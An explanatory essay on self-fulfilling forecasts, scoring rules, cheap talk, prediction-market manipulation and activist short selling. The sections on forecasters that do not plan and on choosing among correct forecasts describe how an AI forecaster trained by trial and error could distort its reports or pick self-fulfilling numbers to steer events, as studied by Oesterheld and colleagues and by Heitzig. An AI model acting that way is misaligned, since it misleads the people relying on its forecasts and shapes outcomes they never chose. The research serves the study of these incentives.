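The distortion can run upwards or downwards. Chan showed that when the probability moves towards the forecast, as it does here, the forecaster overstates probabilities above 50% and understates those below. The pattern reverses when a confident forecast makes the outcome it predicts less likely. If supporters of a candidate stay at home because a forecast calls victory nearly certain, the forecaster scores better by understating the candidate's chances. In both cases the forecaster gains by making the outcome more predictable.

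### How large the distortion can be

Caspar Oesterheld, Johannes Treutlein, Emery Cooper and Rubi Hudson studied the general problem in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. In their setting, a principal asks an expert (a person or an AI system) for the probabilities of a list of outcomes. The expert knows how its report will change those probabilities, but the principal does not. The expert picks the report with the highest expected score, which is called performatively optimal. Oesterheld and colleagues count a report as honest if it is a fixed point, meaning it matches what the expert believes after making it.

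They first asked how often the best report is honest. For two outcomes under the Brier score, the best report p satisfies the following condition, unless it is 0% or 100%:

p − f(p) = f′(p) × (p − ½)

Here f(p) is the probability that results from the report, and f′(p) is the influence, meaning how many points the probability moves for each point of change in the forecast. The left side is the overstatement. It is zero only if the forecast has no influence at that point or the best report is exactly 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues proved a general version for all smooth, strictly proper scoring rules. If the audience's reaction is drawn at random from a broad family of smooth curves, there is zero chance that an optimal report other than 0% or 100% is also a fixed point.

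By the same equation, the error under the Brier score is at most half the influence, because p is never more than ½ away from ½. In the share example, the influence is 0.5, so the error can be at most 25 points, and the actual error is 20. Under the logarithmic score, the error is at most about 0.22 times the influence.

With two outcomes and a known limit on influence, a designer can make the error as small as desired by using a rule whose rewards grow exponentially with the stated probability. But such a rule penalizes mistakes very unevenly. To keep the error below one point when the influence is 0.5, it must penalize the same misreport about 4,000 times as heavily near 67% as near 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that every rule that guarantees such a small error has this kind of imbalance. They warn that an AI system trained on one may forecast badly where the penalty for mistakes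 is small.

With three or more outcomes, even this is impossible. A two-outcome forecast can only go up or down, but a three-outcome forecast can also shift probability between outcomes in a way that leaves the score of an honest report unchanged. A small misreport of this kind lowers the expected score only slightly, and the audience constructed in the proof responds to it by making the outcome more predictable. For any proper rule the principal chooses, some audience of this kind makes a dishonest report the best one.

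By the theorem, the unavoidable error grows at least in proportion to the influence when influence is small. But the constant in the proof is only about 0.013, so an influence of 0.1 guarantees an error of at least about 0.001. The theorem rules out a perfect fix, but it does not show that the best available rule would perform badly. Boeken and colleagues later proved a general impossibility result for performative forecasts and identified two ways around it.

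To see what errors the ordinary Brier score might produce, Oesterheld and colleagues generated 1,000 random reactions to a forecast over five outcomes and computed the best report for each. In the 948 cases where the computation finished within two minutes, the average distance between the report and the resulting probabilities was 0.10, equivalent to wrongly moving seven percentage points from one outcome to another. In a quarter of cases the distance was above 0.138. The error correlated somewhat more strongly with how uneven the fixed point was (0.41) than with how much influence the expert had (0.31). But these random audiences were very responsive, with an average influence of about 0.56, so the simulation is weak evidence about a forecaster whom few people follow.

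### Small influence

Most forecasters have little influence on the events they forecast, so their incentive to distort a forecast is weak. In the next table, the fixed point of the share example stays at 60% while the forecaster's influence varies. The values come from a formula that Chan derived for the Brier score.

| Influence | Best report | Resulting probability | Gain in score over honesty |
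|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 61.3% | 60.1% | 0.0001 |
| 0.25 | 65.0% | 61.3% | 0.001 |
| 0.40 | 80.0% | 68.0% | 0.008 |
| 0.50 | 100% | 80.0% | 0.04 |

The gain shrinks faster than the influence. At an influence of 0.10, the gain is also tiny compared with the effect of luck, which moves the score of a single 60% forecast by about 0.1. A system that learned purely by trial and error would need millions of forecasts to tell such a gain from chance, but only a few hundred at an influence of 0.50.

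Competition can also keep influence low. Oesterheld and colleagues modelled a prediction market in which the published probability is an average of the traders' forecasts, weighted by their capital. If every trader is small, the market settles close to a fixed point. This assumes that the traders act separately. If one owner chose the forecasts for a hundred accounts, the accounts' weights would add up.

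*Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* notes that a system's influence, even if small, may compound if it makes many predictions. For example, a forecaster that publishes daily on the same company could gradually shift opinion about it, although no single forecast has much effect.

Some experimental evidence suggests that people adapt to AI predictions. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) offered people two boxes. Box A held $1. Box B held $3 if an AI had predicted that the person would take only Box B, and nothing if it had predicted that they would take both. The "AI" actually made no predictions. In one experiment, 41 of 100 participants gave up the certain dollar and took only Box B, compared with 26 of 100 when a random wheel determined what Box B held.

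In another experiment, 201 people played five rounds. For some the prediction was always "both boxes", and for the others it was always "only Box B". The predictions never changed, but their overall accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2%. The rise came from the "both boxes" group. Naito and Shirado regard this as consistent with a self-fulfilling prophecy, but a simpler explanation is that Box B was empty in every round for that group, so anyone who took it alone earned nothing and had good reason to switch. The experiment shows that a forecast can become accurate because people adapt to its consequences, but not how far people would move towards a published forecast that didn't affect what they earned.

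### Forecasters that do not plan

Whether the third premise holds depends on how the forecaster learns, as two simple learners in the share example show. The forecaster doesn't need to think about its readers or plan how to move them.

The first learner adjusts each forecast towards what happened after the last one and, much like the retrained forecaster described earlier, settles around the honest 60%. It treats each outcome as given and adjusts only to fit that outcome better. *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, by Treutlein and Hudson, examines training of this kind. The stop-gradient in the title is a programming instruction that makes the training calculation ignore the forecast's effect on the outcome.

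The second learner tries 60% in some months and 70% in others, then favours whichever scored better. Since 70% scores −0.23 on average and 60% scores −0.24, its forecast drifts up to 100%. This happens without planning and without any information that it has readers. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that several common training methods, including standard forms of reinforcement learning, work like the second learner. A search over training settings that keeps the best-scoring version does too.

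Developers now train language models to forecast by reinforcement learning on these scores. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) used the negative Brier score as the reward for a 14-billion-parameter model. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compared five strictly proper rules as rewards and stated that all five encourage truthful reporting. That is correct for its training data, which came from past news events. *AlphaBet* (2026) also trained on resolved questions. A forecast cannot change a past event, so the second premise fails during such training, and trial and error leads to honest reports.

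Other developers have started training models on events that have not happened yet. In *FutureWorld*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models answer 500 questions each evening, looked up the answers about a day later, and used the negative Brier score to update the models. One example question is whether the highest temperature in Dallas will be 84–85°F, which no forecast could affect. But a question on the project's benchmark is which words Google will say on its next earnings call, and the people who choose those words could read a forecast.

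Even so, this system has little opportunity to learn to steer events. The training procedure stores the forecasts and does not depend on anyone reading them. It also samples four answers to each question and rewards each one relative to the others. All four are scored against the same outcome, so if a published answer did change that outcome, the other three would share most of the benefit.

Oesterheld and colleagues caution that, when making new predictions, a model may pursue a different objective from the one its training was meant to reward. A model trained to forecast past events might have learned to report what it expects, or it might have learned to seek high scores by any available means. Its forecasts of past events would look the same in either case.

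### Choosing among several correct forecasts

A forecaster that always publishes a fixed point may still have several to choose from. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper whose AI forecasts how likely a bank is to suffer a run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money, and forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each prove correct if published.

The Brier score ranks the 60% forecast last, with an expected penalty of 0.24. The other two tie at 0.09, since a bank that will probably fail is as predictable as one that will probably survive. If the AI may also publish incorrect forecasts, it gets its lowest penalty under the paper's reaction curve, 0.054, by forecasting that a run is certain, which makes the actual probability of a run about 95%. The best forecast that leaves the bank likely to survive is about 3%, with a penalty of 0.078.

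As in the bank example, a fixed point that lies between two others never scores best of the three under any strictly proper score. If the score treats both outcomes alike, the fixed point furthest from 50% scores best. The exponential rule that keeps two-outcome forecasts nearly honest still rewards some fixed points more than others. Under that rule, the best-scoring fixed point is the one that gives the highest probability to a particular outcome chosen by the designer. If the designer had chosen the run, the AI would publish about 90%.

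Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, argues that choosing among forecasts that would all be correct is an act. In his example, a founder asks an AI how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors will also read the answer. If the AI announced 10%, 80% or 90%, the announcement would make that number correct. By choosing one, the AI decides something about her company that her question left open. Heitzig worries that a capable system could learn to use this freedom to bring about outcomes it prefers. He proposes that the system instead report a set of probabilities determined by a fixed rule.

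However, the forecaster's reason for choosing a number matters. A forecaster that picks 90% because it scores better than 80% is steering, even though the forecast is accurate. One that reaches 10% because it started with a low estimate and kept correcting it has also affected the company, but it did not choose the number for its effect. Oesterheld and colleagues think the second kind is probably safer for this reason. It can still do great harm, because in the bank example a forecaster that happened to start at 70% and corrected itself after each result would move towards 90%.

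## Why readers believe an author who trades

An author who has shorted a share wants readers to sell it, whatever the facts, so it is not obvious why readers who know about the short would believe the author. Economists have studied this problem since the early 1980s, and their answers depend mostly on whether readers can check the author's claims.

### Talk that costs nothing

Cheap talk is a message that the speaker loses nothing by sending and the listener cannot verify. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled it with a well-informed sender and a receiver whose action affects them both. They showed that when the two want different things, the sender in effect reveals only a range in which the truth lies.

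Suppose an author knows how serious the flaws in a company's accounts are, on a scale from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely. A reader who owns the shares wants to sell a percentage of them equal to that number. The author wants the reader to sell 10 percentage points more. If the reader took the author's figures at face value, the author would add 10 to each. The reader would learn to subtract 10, the author would start adding 20, and the figures would soon be useless to the reader.

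Readers can still believe a vaguer message. Suppose the author reports only whether the figure is below or above 30. The reader guesses 15 and sells 15% if the report is "below", or guesses 65 and sells 65% if it is "above". An author who found exactly 30 wants 40% sold, which is 25 points away from either result. With any lower figure the author prefers the 15% sale, and with any higher figure the 65% sale, so the author never gains by lying about the range.

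Wolitzky (2024) shows in *Cheap Talk*, an MIT lecture, that each range in this set-up must be wider than the one below it by four times the author's bias.

| Extra selling the author wants | Most detailed message a reader can believe |
|---|---|
| None | The exact figure |
| 5 points | One of three ranges: 0–13, 13–47 or 47–100 |
| 10 points | One of two ranges: 0–30 or 30–100 |
| 25 points or more | Nothing |

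A short seller's bias is usually worse than any of these, because short sellers always profit more when more readers sell. If readers can only sell or hold, and the author wants them to sell whatever the truth, they learn nothing from claims that can't be checked and carry no penalty if false.

Such an author may still be credible when making a comparison. In one of Wolitzky's examples, a seller has two products and cares only about making a sale. The seller raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3 by naming the better product, and would gain nothing by naming the worse one instead. Similarly, an author who would profit equally from a fall in either of two shares can credibly tell readers which is weaker. The author would lose that credibility if one fall were more profitable than the other. In Chung and Harbaugh's experiment on such recommendations, people who knew that the expert favoured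 one option partly discounted advice to take it, and more often took neither.

### Honest mistakes and lies

Readers can also judge an author by past predictions. Benabou and Laroque (1992), in *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets*, studied commentators who have private information about an asset and can profit by distorting what they announce. If that information were perfect, a single false announcement would expose a liar. Benabou and Laroque assumed it is imperfect, so honest commentators are sometimes wrong too. A dishonest commentator can then manipulate prices repeatedly without the public ever becoming certain of the dishonesty.

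Suppose every author's private information is right 80% of the time. Honest authors publish what it indicates. Dishonest authors publish the opposite and trade against the readers who believe them, so their calls are right 20% of the time. A reader is 90% sure that a particular author is honest. If 100 authors who look like this one each made one call, the expected results would be as follows.

| | Right calls | Wrong calls |
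|---|---|---|
| 90 honest authors | 72 | 18 |
| 10 dishonest authors | 2 | 8 |

If the call is right, the chance that the author is honest rises to 72/74, or about 97%. If it is wrong, the chance drops to 18/26, or about 69%. Most wrong calls come from honest authors because there are more of them. A sensible reader who has just lost money will therefore still think the author is probably honest. One right call after that brings the chance back to exactly 90%.

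Trust falls below 50% once wrong calls outnumber right ones by two. At that point the author's calls are more likely to be wrong than right, so readers have no reason to follow them. A dishonest author who reverses every call reaches this point after three or four calls on average. But about one honest author in 16 will also reach it eventually, through bad luck.

Dishonest authors do much better if they lie less often. If they reverse only one call in four, they are right 65% of the time, and a wrong call lowers a reader's trust only from 90% to 84%. Trust takes around 40 calls to fall below 50%. Even a reader certain of the dishonesty would do well to keep following the calls, since most are right. The author can also save the lie for when it would earn the most. Reputation therefore restrains authors only while future profits from trust exceed the profit from one big lie, and it hardly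 restrains someone who is about to retire or can start again under another name.

This calculation also assumes that readers can tell whether a prediction was right, and that their own selling did not make it come true. If a liar's warnings caused prices to fall as often as honest warnings correctly predicted a fall, the liar would lose no trust.

Benabou and Laroque concluded that where truthfulness is hard to verify, it may be necessary to restrict trading by people with inside information.

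### Why a small investor publishes

Restricting authors' trading could also end useful research. An investor who discovers that a share is overpriced often cannot correct the price alone. Gromb and Vayanos (2010), in *Limits of Arbitrage*, list the obstacles: the risk of the trade, the cost of short selling, lenders' limits on borrowing and a shortage of capital. *The Limits of Arbitrage* (1997) adds that the professionals who trade against mispricing mostly use other people's money, and that their trading may fail when prices are furthest from true value.

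Suppose an investor spends $200,000 on research and finds that a company valued at $1 billion is worth half that. The investor shorts $1 million of its shares, a thousandth of the company and far too little to move the price. The lender of the shares charges 20% a year. If other investors take three years to notice the problem, the fees come to about $600,000, which is more than the $500,000 gain. If the price doubles first, the investor is down $1 million and may have to close the trade before it falls. If the investor publishes the research and the price halves within a week, the fee is trivial, and the gain covers the research and leaves about $300,000.

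Ljungqvist and Qian (2016), in *How Constraining Are Limits to Arbitrage?*, documented this strategy in 124 American campaigns between 2006 and 2011. Small investors revealed what they had found so that existing shareholders would sell. They targeted shareholders because shareholders can sell without borrowing shares. On this argument, the trading profit pays for research that would otherwise not happen, and the price reaches its proper level sooner.

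Ljungqvist and Qian reach a different conclusion from Benabou and Laroque largely because they assume that investors can reveal information credibly, whereas Benabou and Laroque's readers have to rely on the commentator's word. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* draws the same distinction between economic models of verifiable disclosure, in which people can withhold information but cannot lie, and cheap-talk models, in which they can lie freely. A report that reproduces land records to prove that a factory does not exist is close to verifiable disclosure, while one that relies on unnamed former employees is close to cheap talk.

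An author can still tell half-truths with evidence that readers can check. Sceptical readers can assume the worst about what an author leaves out only if they know the author has something to leave out. Readers of the story about the missing factory can't tell whether the author also visited three others and found them busy.

An author's short position is some evidence of sincerity if the author has to hold it until the facts come out, because a false claim would then lose them money. If they buy the shares back two days after publishing, they profit from readers believing the claim, whether or not it is true. The case for publishing also assumes that the price was wrong to begin with, since the same campaign would make a correct price wrong.

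### Betting on events one can change

In a prediction market, a contract pays $1 if an event happens, and many people treat its price as a forecast. Misleading other traders can be profitable here too. In July 2017 an unknown polling outfit called Delphi Analytica published a poll that put the musician Kid Rock ahead of Michigan's senator, Debbie Stabenow. The next day, a contract on Stabenow's re-election fell from 78 cents to as low as 63 on the betting site PredictIt before ending at 70. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World*, which collects such cases, quotes reporting that nobody knew whether the poll was real. The political scientist Michael McDonald thought its makers mainly wanted to troll the press and secondarily to move the market. Kid Rock later said he would take a "hard look" at running, so the poll may have affected the race as well as the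 price.

A trader may also be able to change the event directly. *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (2014) gives the example of a congressional aide, who may know better than the public how a vote will go and also be able to sway it. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, give the examples of a market on terrorist attacks, which might encourage terrorism, and a company's internal market on a product launch, which might encourage sabotage. The Pentagon cancelled a planned market on political events in 2003 amid similar fears, although Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, note that the market would not have let traders bet on where or when attacks would happen.

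Shi and colleagues looked for payment schemes that never reward a participant for harming the principal, and they call such schemes principal-aligned. For example, suppose a company pays an employee $1 minus the Brier penalty for forecasting whether a product will ship on time. An employee who says 20% receives 36 cents if it ships and 96 cents if it doesn't, and so gains 60 cents from a delay. If the company adds a $1 bonus for shipping on time, the employee receives $1.36 if it ships and 96 cents if it doesn't, and so loses 40 cents from a delay. The bonus does not depend on the forecast, so it gives the employee no new reason to misreport. With a smaller bonus, an employee who forecasts a 0% chance would still gain from a delay, because the forecast payment alone is a full dollar higher if the product is late.

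Removing forecasters' incentive to cause bad outcomes can be expensive. A company can pay many forecasters cheaply by rewarding each for improving a shared forecast, because the total depends only on how much the forecast improves. But if any of fifty employees could sabotage a launch, each of them needs a separate bonus. Shi and colleagues proved that a principal-aligned scheme, which gives no participant a reason to act against the company's interests, costs more than an ordinary one by a factor that grows, in the worst case, in proportion to the number of participants. A public betting market cannot remove the incentive without a subsidy, because every contract has two sides and one of them gains when the event goes badly.

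### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Earlier research mostly concluded that other traders quickly undo any attempt to manipulate a prediction market. Rasooly and Rozzi tested this on 817 markets on Manifold, a site where users traded a currency they could convert into charitable donations. In each market they randomly chose to bet enough to raise the price by five percentage points, bet enough to lower it by five, or do nothing. The 10-point gap between the raised and lowered markets was still 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60.

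These bets contained no information, but other traders could not know that. In Rasooly and Rozzi's model, a false price lasts longer when traders adjust their beliefs towards it. The data fit this explanation. Prices recovered 47% of the shift within a week in markets whose question also appeared on Metaculus, another forecasting site, and 23% in other markets, though the difference was only marginally significant. The markets were small, with 27 traders on average, and the researchers excluded any that would have cost more than about $2 to move. A follow-up with similarly small bets on 110 markets that used a currency redeemable for dollars gave broadly similar results.

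Larger markets cost more to move, but a rich trader may be willing to pay. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) cites theoretical and empirical work in which well-funded traders keep prices distorted for meaningful periods. It also says that distorted odds could influence an election, since some people now consult market odds alongside polls.

Investigators rarely have direct evidence of a trader's motive. *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket* (2026), a study of one of the largest prediction markets, explicitly avoids inferring intent from price movements. Inside knowledge can also be hard to distinguish from control over the event. Tupikova (2026) reports in *Polymarket Referred Dozens of Its Own Traders to the Justice Department* that a soldier faces charges over bets that Venezuela's Nicolás Maduro would be captured, which allegedly grew from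 $33,000 to over $400,000. The charges allege insider trading, not that anyone changed the outcome to win a bet.

The best evidence of traders changing an outcome comes from Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*. They studied a Polymarket contract that pays $1 if the price of Bitcoin is higher at the end of a five-minute window than at the start. If the price is close to its starting level in the last few seconds, someone who holds 20,000 of these contracts can buy enough Bitcoin to push it above that level. Even if the purchase loses $3,000 when the price falls back, the contracts pay $20,000.

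After the contract launched in February 2026, net order flow in Bitcoin on Binance, the largest crypto exchange, jumped by about 50% in the ten seconds before each settlement. When the contract had been close to even, about a quarter of the price movement reversed within ten seconds, which would be odd if the traders had been acting on real news. Sides that the market rated at least 90% likely to win normally lost 1% of the time, but 34% of the time when an unusually large late push went against them. Dai and colleagues attribute $8.2 million of profit over two months to 821 accounts. Retail traders lost $7.6 million in the same windows.

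The profit figures need some caution because the researchers identified manipulators by their gains in the suspicious windows. A rule change provides a better test. In August 2026 Polymarket began settling the contract on an average price, soon taken over the final 60 seconds, so a push in the last ten seconds moved the settlement price only a sixth as far. The accounts the same method had identified before the change made $7.4 million in the 79 days before it and $8,000 in the 79 days after. Accounts picked for past winnings would probably have earned less later anyway, but luck does not explain why the burst of last-second trading also largely disappeared.

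## Activist short selling and the ethics of trading on one's own research

An activist short seller bets that a company's shares will fall and then publishes research against the company. Traders have done this openly for decades. There is now a fair amount of evidence on how often their research is right, and people have long argued about whether the practice is fair to readers.

### How a campaign works

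A campaign starts with an investigation, often of a company whose shares have recently risen a lot. Brendel and Ryans (2021), in *Responding to Activist Short Sellers*, studied 351 reports that 25 repeat short sellers published on US-listed companies between 1996 and 2018. 55% of the reports included evidence from outside the company's SEC filings, such as private investigators' findings, and slightly over half alleged securities fraud.

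An activist short seller shorts the shares or buys put options, then publishes the report on their own website, on a site such as Seeking Alpha or at an investment conference. Companies responded to only 31% of the reports that Brendel and Ryans studied, usually with a denial. They sued or threatened to sue after 6% of reports, and hired outside lawyers to investigate the allegations after 4%. From the day before publication to 60 days after, the average target's stock lost 17% relative to its expected return.

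Finally, the author closes the position by buying back the shares or selling the options. Financial Advisor's *Hedge Funds Ensnared in Expansive DOJ Probe Into Short Selling* describes bouts of panic selling, "sometimes mere minutes or hours" long, in which short sellers can take their profits. Readers often know that the author had a position but not when the author closed it.

### The defence and the objections to it

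Short sellers argue that their campaigns expose fraud, that somebody has to pay for the research, that they declare their bias, and that readers can judge the evidence for themselves.

Some short-selling campaigns expose fraud. Schneider's *Coming Up Short* describes Nikola, a would-be maker of electric and hydrogen trucks that reached a market value of $30 billion in 2020 without having sold a vehicle. That September, a short seller called the company an "intricate fraud". Its shares fell by more than 11% that day and another 14.5% the next, and a court later convicted its founder of securities fraud. Immediately after a short seller's report on Gowex, a Spanish wifi company, its chief executive confessed to falsifying the accounts.

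In larger samples, about a third of allegations are later confirmed. *Short Campaigns by Hedge Funds* (Appel and Fos, 2023) covers 323 campaigns that 53 named hedge funds ran between 1996 and 2019. It excludes claims that a share was merely overpriced, compares a subset of the remaining allegations with later events, and counts 34% as confirmed. It also cites a study by Kartapanis that put the figure for fraud allegations at about 30%. In the years after a campaign, targets were more likely than similar companies to force out their chief executive, face lawsuits or leave the stock exchange through bankruptcy. *Textual Analysis of Short-seller Research Reports* (Han and Lopez-Lira, 2021) finds that the more a report concerned fraud, the further the shares fell in the long run.

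The other two-thirds of allegations were not necessarily false, since some frauds stay hidden. But Appel and Fos were also generous in counting some allegations as confirmed. In 2012 the investor Bill Ackman called Herbalife, a seller of nutrition products, a pyramid scheme. Herbalife later paid $200 million to settle charges of misleading consumers, but the regulator did not call it a pyramid scheme. Appel and Fos counted the campaign as a success and acknowledged that this was a judgement call.

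A report may also help cause the trouble it predicts. A company whose shares have collapsed finds it harder to raise money, which makes bankruptcy more likely. Appel and Fos say their comparison cannot separate this effect from skill at picking weak companies. A penalty for accounts the company filed before the report is better evidence, because the report cannot have caused the false accounts. Brendel and Ryans found that SEC enforcement over accounting was especially common among targets that had responded by launching internal investigations.

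The argument about paying for research is strongest for small investors, who can't correct a price with their own money, and weaker for large hedge funds. Appel and Fos found no link between a fund's size and its likelihood of running a campaign. Experience of public fights with companies distinguished the funds that ran campaigns. Activist funds made up less than a quarter of all hedge funds but ran nearly 80% of the campaigns.

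In the first few weeks, a short seller's profit also depends only weakly on being right. From 20 trading days before an announcement to 20 days after it, the targets of campaigns that proved right fell by 10.8% on average, while the targets of campaigns that were wrong or unproven fell by 6.9%. After 200 days, the gap had widened to about 25 percentage points. Appel and Fos urge caution about this comparison because it sorts campaigns by how they turned out. Still, it suggests that an author who keeps the position open has much more reason to check the facts than one who closes it early.

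Authors who disclose a short position tell readers that they gain if the price falls, but usually not how large the position is, when the options expire, who else is paying them or when they plan to close the position. The size would be useful to know because, according to the model in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Looking Under the Hood of Activist Fraud Campaigns* (2024), traders take bigger risks when they have better information. The model therefore predicts that the more shares an author has shorted before alleging fraud, the worse the consequences for the target will be.

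Readers of a short seller's report often have to act before they can check its evidence. Only 23% of the allegations that Appel and Fos examined were verifiable at the time, even counting those whose proof lay in the company's internal books. The verifiable allegations were about two-thirds more likely than the others to be confirmed later, but Appel and Fos did not find strong evidence that share prices reacted more to them. Being free to judge the evidence also doesn't help a shareholder who never sees the report and has to sell that week for some other reason.

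### Farmland Partners

On 11 July 2018 an author using the name Rota Fortunae published an article on Seeking Alpha about Farmland Partners, a Colorado property company. The headline claimed that the company was at risk of insolvency. Its shares fell 39% that day.

The author was David Quinton Matthews, an investment adviser in Dallas. Farmland sued him for defamation. Institutional Investor reported that he settled and published a statement listing seven factual errors. He admitted that the evidence did not support his accusations that Farmland had manipulated its earnings and done business with related parties. He also said the headline was inaccurate. The settlement included his trading profits and those of his partner and clients, one of whom was his father.

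Matthews had never heard of Farmland until Sabrepoint, a hedge fund and his biggest client, asked his firm to research it. By his account, Sabrepoint told him it had already shorted the shares. The fund paid him more than $100,000 in fees that year. He also bought put options that would pay only if the shares fell significantly soon after he published his article. Sabrepoint denied any involvement in the article, and the judge found no evidence that it had controlled Matthews or what he wrote.

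An admission made in a settlement is weaker evidence than a verdict, because the parties negotiate its wording. But Schneider notes that Farmland's auditors also confirmed that the company was not lending to related parties. The judge had already refused to dismiss the case, finding enough evidence to support an inference of "actual malice", which in American libel law means knowing that a statement is false or recklessly ignoring whether it is true. Matthews admitted that his statements were incorrect, but not that he knew this when he published them.

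Matthews might have believed everything he wrote and still had a reason to be careless. A short seller told Institutional Investor that Matthews may have rushed because he had bought options close to expiry before finishing the research. If he had shorted the shares instead, he could have spent another month checking the loans.

The article harmed Farmland for much longer than the options lasted. The company's shares took more than two years to return to their earlier price. Shareholders also sued the company over their losses after the article, and the case lasted until May 2022.

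### Pseudonymous attacks and price reversals

In *Short and Distort* (2020), Joshua Mitts, a law professor at Columbia University, looked for behaviour similar to the Farmland case across a whole website. He began with 14,730 articles that Seeking Alpha had published as "Short Ideas" between 2010 and 2017. Three workers checked each author's profile, and Mitts classed an author as pseudonymous if all three agreed that the profile did not identify a real person. He kept only articles about companies worth at least $2 billion, then matched pseudonymous articles with real-name articles about companies of similar size, profitability, volatility and industry. This left 2,900 articles, of which 1,720 were pseudonymous.

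Prices fell by about 1% around both kinds of article. With the pseudonymous ones, a $100 share dropped by $1.06 on average, then regained 33 cents between the second and fifth trading days. Mitts estimated the total mispricing at $20.1 billion.

Mitts found more direct evidence in the options market. On the day of a pseudonymous article, the number of outstanding call options was about 7% lower, relative to puts, than expected from the matched articles. Those counts lag by a day, so the unusual trading took place the day before publication. During the rebound, demand switched to calls. It seems that somebody had bet on the fall and then on the recovery. Mitts could not prove that the authors made these trades, but he pointed out that only the author, people the author had told and possibly Seeking Alpha's editors could have known that an article was coming.

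He also tested the theory that a dishonest commentator can profit until readers lose trust. The reversals and the unusual options trading were concentrated among authors who had no history or whose earlier articles had not led to reversals. Pseudonymous authors were more likely to stop publishing once prices no longer responded to their articles, as one would expect if they were starting again under new names.

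Short sellers objected strongly. In 2020 Coffee and Mitts petitioned the SEC for new rules on short sellers who publish and then quickly close their positions. SEC's *Comments on Request for rulemaking on Short and Distort* lists two responses, one from the National Investor Relations Institute and one from Carson Block, who founded the short-selling firm Muddy Waters. Block's 23-page letter, Block (2022), in *Distorting the Shorts*, reanalysed Mitts's data. He divided the 1,720 pseudonymous articles into three groups:

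| Group | Articles | Price after publication |
|---|---|---|
| Author disclosed a short position | 359 | Fell, with no significant rebound |
| No disclosed short, and within 10 days of the company's earnings announcement | 402 | Fell and rebounded |
| All others | 959 | Barely moved (−0.27%) |

Block's most serious criticism concerns earnings. Prices and options trading are unusually active around earnings announcements, and Mitts did not match his articles by how close they were to an announcement. Block also showed that the rebound disappears if the sample includes companies worth $1.5 billion or more. Mitts had justified his cutoff by arguing that small companies' prices respond too slowly for a reversal to show up within days, but a robust effect should survive a modest change in the threshold.

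Block's complaint that only 21% of the authors disclosed a short position is less damaging. Mitts replied in the New York Times that some authors could be lying about their positions, and a manipulator would have good reason to lie. A few profitable manipulations would hardly show up in an average over 1,720 articles, so Block's point that the total mispricing was 0.02% of the companies' combined value does not settle much either.

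Mitts's one detailed example has not held up well. In November 2016, a pseudonymous author called SkyTides published an article attacking Insulet, a maker of insulin pumps. The shares fell 6.9% in three days and then recovered, which Mitts presented as evidence of manipulation. Block found that the shares of ten similar companies fell by an average of 5.2% over the same days, so much of the drop probably had nothing to do with the article. SkyTides gave Block a tax form that showed a profit of $1,369.91 on Insulet options. Block says SkyTides made those trades before an earlier article, not the one Mitts studied.

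Both men had a stake in how readers received their work. Block makes his living from short selling. Prentice (2022) reports in *How a Columbia professor became the scourge of activist short sellers* that Farmland hired Mitts as an expert weeks after he first published his analysis, and that other targets of short sellers hired him later. Mitts told Reuters that he had stopped such work in April 2020. He disclosed in the paper that he consulted on these disputes.

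Mitts's results are better evidence of suspicious trading around some articles than of widespread fraud by activist short sellers. Studies of professional short sellers are more favourable. Appel and Fos studied only named funds and found no evidence of manipulation, and the falls in price did not reverse over the following 100 trading days. Brendel and Ryans studied 351 reports, 56 of them anonymous, and found that the targets of the anonymous reports fared no differently afterwards from the other targets. Ogorodniks and Sirbu (2020) examined 940 campaigns and concluded that short sellers were well informed on average, although in 12% of the campaigns the price fell sharply and then rebounded.

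A rebound in the share price doesn't prove that a report was false. In August 2019 the analyst Harry Markopolos accused General Electric of accounting fraud, and the shares fell 11% in a day. GE denied the accusations and the price recovered. Coffee and Mitts cited the episode in their petition as a recent example of the conduct they wanted regulated. In December 2020 GE agreed to pay a $200 million penalty after the SEC found violations related to issues that Markopolos had raised.

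### Getting out early

Suppose an author shorts a stock at $50, then publishes a report, which she believes, that values it at $20. A few hours later she buys the stock back at $42. Did she wrong the people who read her report and sold to her at $42 because of it?

At a public debate in 2019, which Block quotes, Mitts himself said there was no problem with building a short position, publishing a report and profiting from the fall in price, provided the report was accurate and its information caused the fall. Short sellers have told him that they close their positions early because they can't be sure how the market will respond. That fear is reasonable, given the cost and risk of a short position.

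Another defence is that the market overreacted. Mitts notes in his online appendix that an author who reverses a position could claim this, and that the claim would make intent hard to prove in court. The defence is weak for this author because she valued the share at $20, and at $42 it still had to fall by more than half to reach that figure. It would be a good defence for an author who had valued the share at $45.

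She could instead say that she was never certain. Perhaps she thought there was a 60% chance that the accounts were false and the share was worth $20, and a 40% chance that they were sound and it was worth $60. Her average estimate is then $36. At $50, her short position has an expected profit of $14 a share. At $42, the expected profit is only $6, with a 40% chance of losing $18, and a cautious trader might well close the position. This explanation clears her of lying about the company, but it makes her published estimate a half-truth, because $20 was what she thought the share was worth if the accusations were true, and she let readers take it for her overall estimate.

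Her readers may also have taken her short position as a sign of sincerity. Once she buys the shares back, that sign is out of date, but the report stays online. Some of those who sold at $42 would surely have waited if they had known she was buying.

Short sellers who exit early give up a lot of money on average. Han and Lopez-Lira found that targets fell by 4.9% on the day of publication and another 18% over the following year. An author who is confident in her research and can afford to wait therefore usually has reason to keep her short position, while one who privately doubts it has reason to close it at once, when the price still reflects what readers believe. A quick exit is only weak evidence of doubt, though, because small investors with expensive loans also have to exit early.

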